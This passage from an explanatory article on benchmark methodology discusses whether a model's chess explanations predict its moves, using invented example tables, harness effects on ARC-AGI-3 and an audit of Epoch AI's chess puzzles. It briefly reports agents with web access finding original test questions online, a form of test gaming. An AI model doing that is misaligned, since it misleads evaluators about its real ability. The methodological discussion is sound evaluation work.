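A user deciding whether to follow a particular piece of advice needs a different analysis, which looks at the items one model explained well and badly. Suppose that a model explains 200 positions and chooses a move in each. The tester calls an explanation good if at least 90% of its checkable claims are true, and settles on that threshold before seeing the moves. These are the invented results:

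| | Right move | Wrong move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 66 | 54 | 120 |
| Poor explanation | 14 | 66 | 80 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The correlation across items comes from the four inner cells. Reading across the rows, call them $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$:

$$\phi = \frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{66 \times 66 - 54 \times 14}{\sqrt{120 \times 80 \times 80 \times 120}} = 0.375$$

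The likelihood ratio is easier to use. Good explanations came with 66 of the 80 right moves (82.5%) and 54 of the 120 wrong ones (45%):

$$\text{LR} = \frac{66/80}{54/120} = \frac{0.825}{0.45} \approx 1.83$$

Before anyone reads an explanation, the odds that the move is right are 80 to 120, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.83 gives 1.22, which is a probability of 55%. This matches the table, where 66 of the 120 well-explained positions had the right move. The 82.5% is the share of right moves that were well explained, not the chance that a well-explained move is right. A poor explanation is more informative in this example, lowering the chance of a right move from 40% to 17.5%.

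With 200 items, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.5 to 2.3, so the link is unlikely to be an accident. But it may only reflect the difficulty of the positions. Suppose that half were easy and half hard:

| | Right moves | With a good explanation | Wrong moves | With a good explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy positions | 70 | 63 (90%) | 30 | 27 (90%) |
| Hard positions | 10 | 3 (30%) | 90 | 27 (30%) |

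These rows add up to the first table, but the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 in each. Once we know whether a position is easy, the explanation adds no information about performance. It helps only a reader who can't judge the difficulty, because it indicates which positions are easy.

To see how much explanations add in real data, the tester should first predict success from a simple baseline and then add the explanation scores. The baseline here could be the share of other models that solved each position. If $y_i$ is 1 for a right move and 0 for a wrong one, and $p_i$ is the predicted chance of a right move, then the average loss and the gain are

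$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big], \qquad \text{gain} = L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{baseline + explanation}}$$

A lower loss means better predictions. For the invented results:

| Information used to predict the move | Loss |
|---|---|
| Overall success rate only | 0.673 |
| Explanation | 0.598 |
| Difficulty | 0.468 |
| Difficulty and explanation | 0.468 |

The explanations seem useful when the baseline is only the success rate, with a gain of 0.075, but the gain drops to zero when the baseline also includes difficulty. In a real study, the tester should fit the predictions on some items and calculate the loss on others, because extra information nearly always improves the fit to data already seen. The same approach works across models, where the obvious baseline is the release date.

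Putting fluency in place of accuracy in the first table tests what a reader can learn from the prose alone.

### False gaps and hidden links

A careful analysis won't rescue a badly run test. Some faults make explaining and performing seem further apart than they are, and others hide a real gap or a real link:

| Fault | Likely effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised items | Hides a gap if the model recalls both move and commentary, and can create one if it recalls only one of them | Write new items |
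| Unequal difficulty | Creates a gap if explaining is simply the easier task | Give people both tasks |
| Narrow range of fluency | Hides a link | Include older and smaller models |
| Output format | Makes right moves look wrong | Count unreadable answers separately |
| Too little reasoning time | Usually lowers performance more than explanation | Report answers that were cut off |
| Hidden tool use | Improves whichever task the tool helps | Check the logs and allow the same tools in both sessions |

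The effect of a narrow range can be drastic. If the true correlation is $r$ and the sample has only a fraction $u$ of the usual spread in fluency, the tester should expect to find roughly

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

If the true correlation between fluency and skill is 0.6 across all models, it falls to 0.07 in a sample with a tenth of the usual spread. A study of today's leading models could therefore find no link even if a strong one exists across all models. Its result would still be correct about how little fluency helps in choosing among those leading models.

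Format problems can change rankings. Desai and colleagues compared some of their results with HELM, an earlier collection of benchmark scores. The two sets of rankings had an average correlation of 0.25 on the four benchmarks that required an exact label in a free-form answer, compared with 0.74 on the other ten. For HELM, the models were first shown worked examples, which probably taught them the format. Desai and colleagues dropped the four benchmarks from their main analysis.

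For chess, *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) reports a separate "sanity" score, the share of positions in which a model's answer is a readable, legal move. If a model gets 60% of positions right and has a sanity score of 70%, it is right in 86% of the positions where it gives a usable answer. But this score doesn't separate unreadable answers from illegal moves, and an illegal move is a failure at chess. *Mystery Game Puzzles* handles this better by recording unreadable answers as unanswered and illegal moves as wrong.

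Testers may also have less control over reasoning time than they think. Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss through several hosting companies and found that the service relaying its requests wasn't passing the reasoning setting to Amazon Bedrock. On Bedrock, the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. A tester who had used only that host might have concluded that more reasoning doesn't help.

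Tool use is harder to spot. Agents with web access sometimes find the original test questions online, and a chatbot that can run code could write a chess program or use an existing one. That is fine if users will have the same tools, but the result then describes the model and its tools together. The result is misleading if the model has the tools only when choosing moves or only when explaining them.

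### The audit of Epoch AI's chess puzzles

In October 2026, Generality Labs, an independent auditor, reviewed Epoch AI's chess puzzles and gave them its "Verified" verdict, but it still found faults. One was that several configurations of Claude often used up their token budgets without submitting a move, which the test counted as a failure. A short explanation of the same position might have fitted within the budget, so someone comparing the two could have wrongly concluded that Claude could explain positions but not play them.

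In version 2, Epoch AI changed what happens when a model runs out of tokens. If a response reaches the model's own output limit, which is 128,000 tokens for most current models, the harness prompts the model to continue. If the model uses its whole budget of a million tokens, the harness prompts it to answer immediately at the lowest reasoning effort and marks the answer as forced. A forced answer is better than a blank, but it isn't good evidence of what the model can do with time to think, so a study of explanations should analyse forced answers separately.

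The audit also covered scoring. In version 1, a model judge extracted the move from each response. Generality Labs found a negligible number of mistakes, but Epoch AI replaced the judge anyway. Models now submit a move through a tool, and a program tidies the punctuation and compares the move with the answer key.

The record-keeping was less reassuring, because token budgets and judge models had varied under a single version label. Two scores with the same label might therefore have come from different tests. Epoch AI has since published the code and a log of changes, but it couldn't establish which version of Stockfish had produced the puzzles. The version probably matters little for most positions, but it might affect whether a difficult position is judged to have only one good move.

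The audit was part of Benchmark Reviews, Epoch AI's programme for publishing information on the quality of benchmarks, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief*. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) give a reason to check audits too, arguing in *Auditing the Audit* that details of how an auditor sets up a test can produce the auditor's conclusions without anyone noticing.

### Why a failure sets only a lower bound

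Even a well-audited test measures a model under one harness. If $s_h$ is the model's true success rate under harness $h$, then its ability is at least

$$\max_h s_h$$

over all the fair harnesses anyone has tried. A new harness can raise this figure but can't lower it. When a model fails, the tester learns that the model and that harness failed together, and some other harness might do better.

The test setup can make a large difference to scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), this score was misleading because the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped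 the oldest moves once the history grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score rose to 38.3%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger effect for a newer model in September 2026. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes of its own choosing, while the other one also preserves its reasoning and summarises long histories:

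| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the other harness, how much Astra reasons hardly matters, though someone who had seen only the standard results would have concluded that it needs a great deal of reasoning to play these games at all.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role in its title. Keeping a model's own thoughts doesn't give it instructions for playing, so the ability must have come mostly from the model. The title would be fairer for a third harness, in which Astra could run code and wrote tools, including a maze solver. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

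Treating a score as a lower bound on ability has limits. Scores are noisy, so picking the best of a dozen runs will overstate ability unless the tester repeats the best setup on new items. Failures are still some evidence that a model lacks the ability, especially when it fails under many harnesses that differ in sensible ways. And a user who has to use a bad harness should care about the score under that harness, even if the model could do better under another.

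A fair test of the execution gap gives a model its best available harness for both explaining and acting. Otherwise the tester may compare a good explanation, which needs little memory, with a performance that failed because the harness kept erasing the model's plans.

### A ten-minute version

A reader with one chatbot can skip the fluency ratings, since the chatbot will almost certainly write well. For chess, the rest takes about two minutes per position:

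1. Take five positions from your own recent games, or play a dozen odd moves to reach new ones. Copy each as a line of text from a free analysis board such as the one on Lichess.
2. In one chat, ask what each side threatens and what would happen after two moves that you name. Tell the chatbot not to recommend a move.
3. In a new chat, with memory and web search off, ask for the best move.
4. Check two specific claims from the explanation on the board, and check the move with the engine.

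The tester records the result for each position, including any where the explanation was right and the move was wrong. Five positions give only a rough estimate of the chatbot's true success rate on similar positions. If all five moves are good, the rate is probably above 55%, and if all five are bad, it is probably below 45%. Three good moves out of five are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

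If time is short, it is better to check the chatbot's moves before its explanations, because explanations are only indirect evidence of how well it plays, and an engine can check the moves in a few seconds. In a subject with no engine, you can test the chatbot on questions from your own work that you have already answered and never put online.
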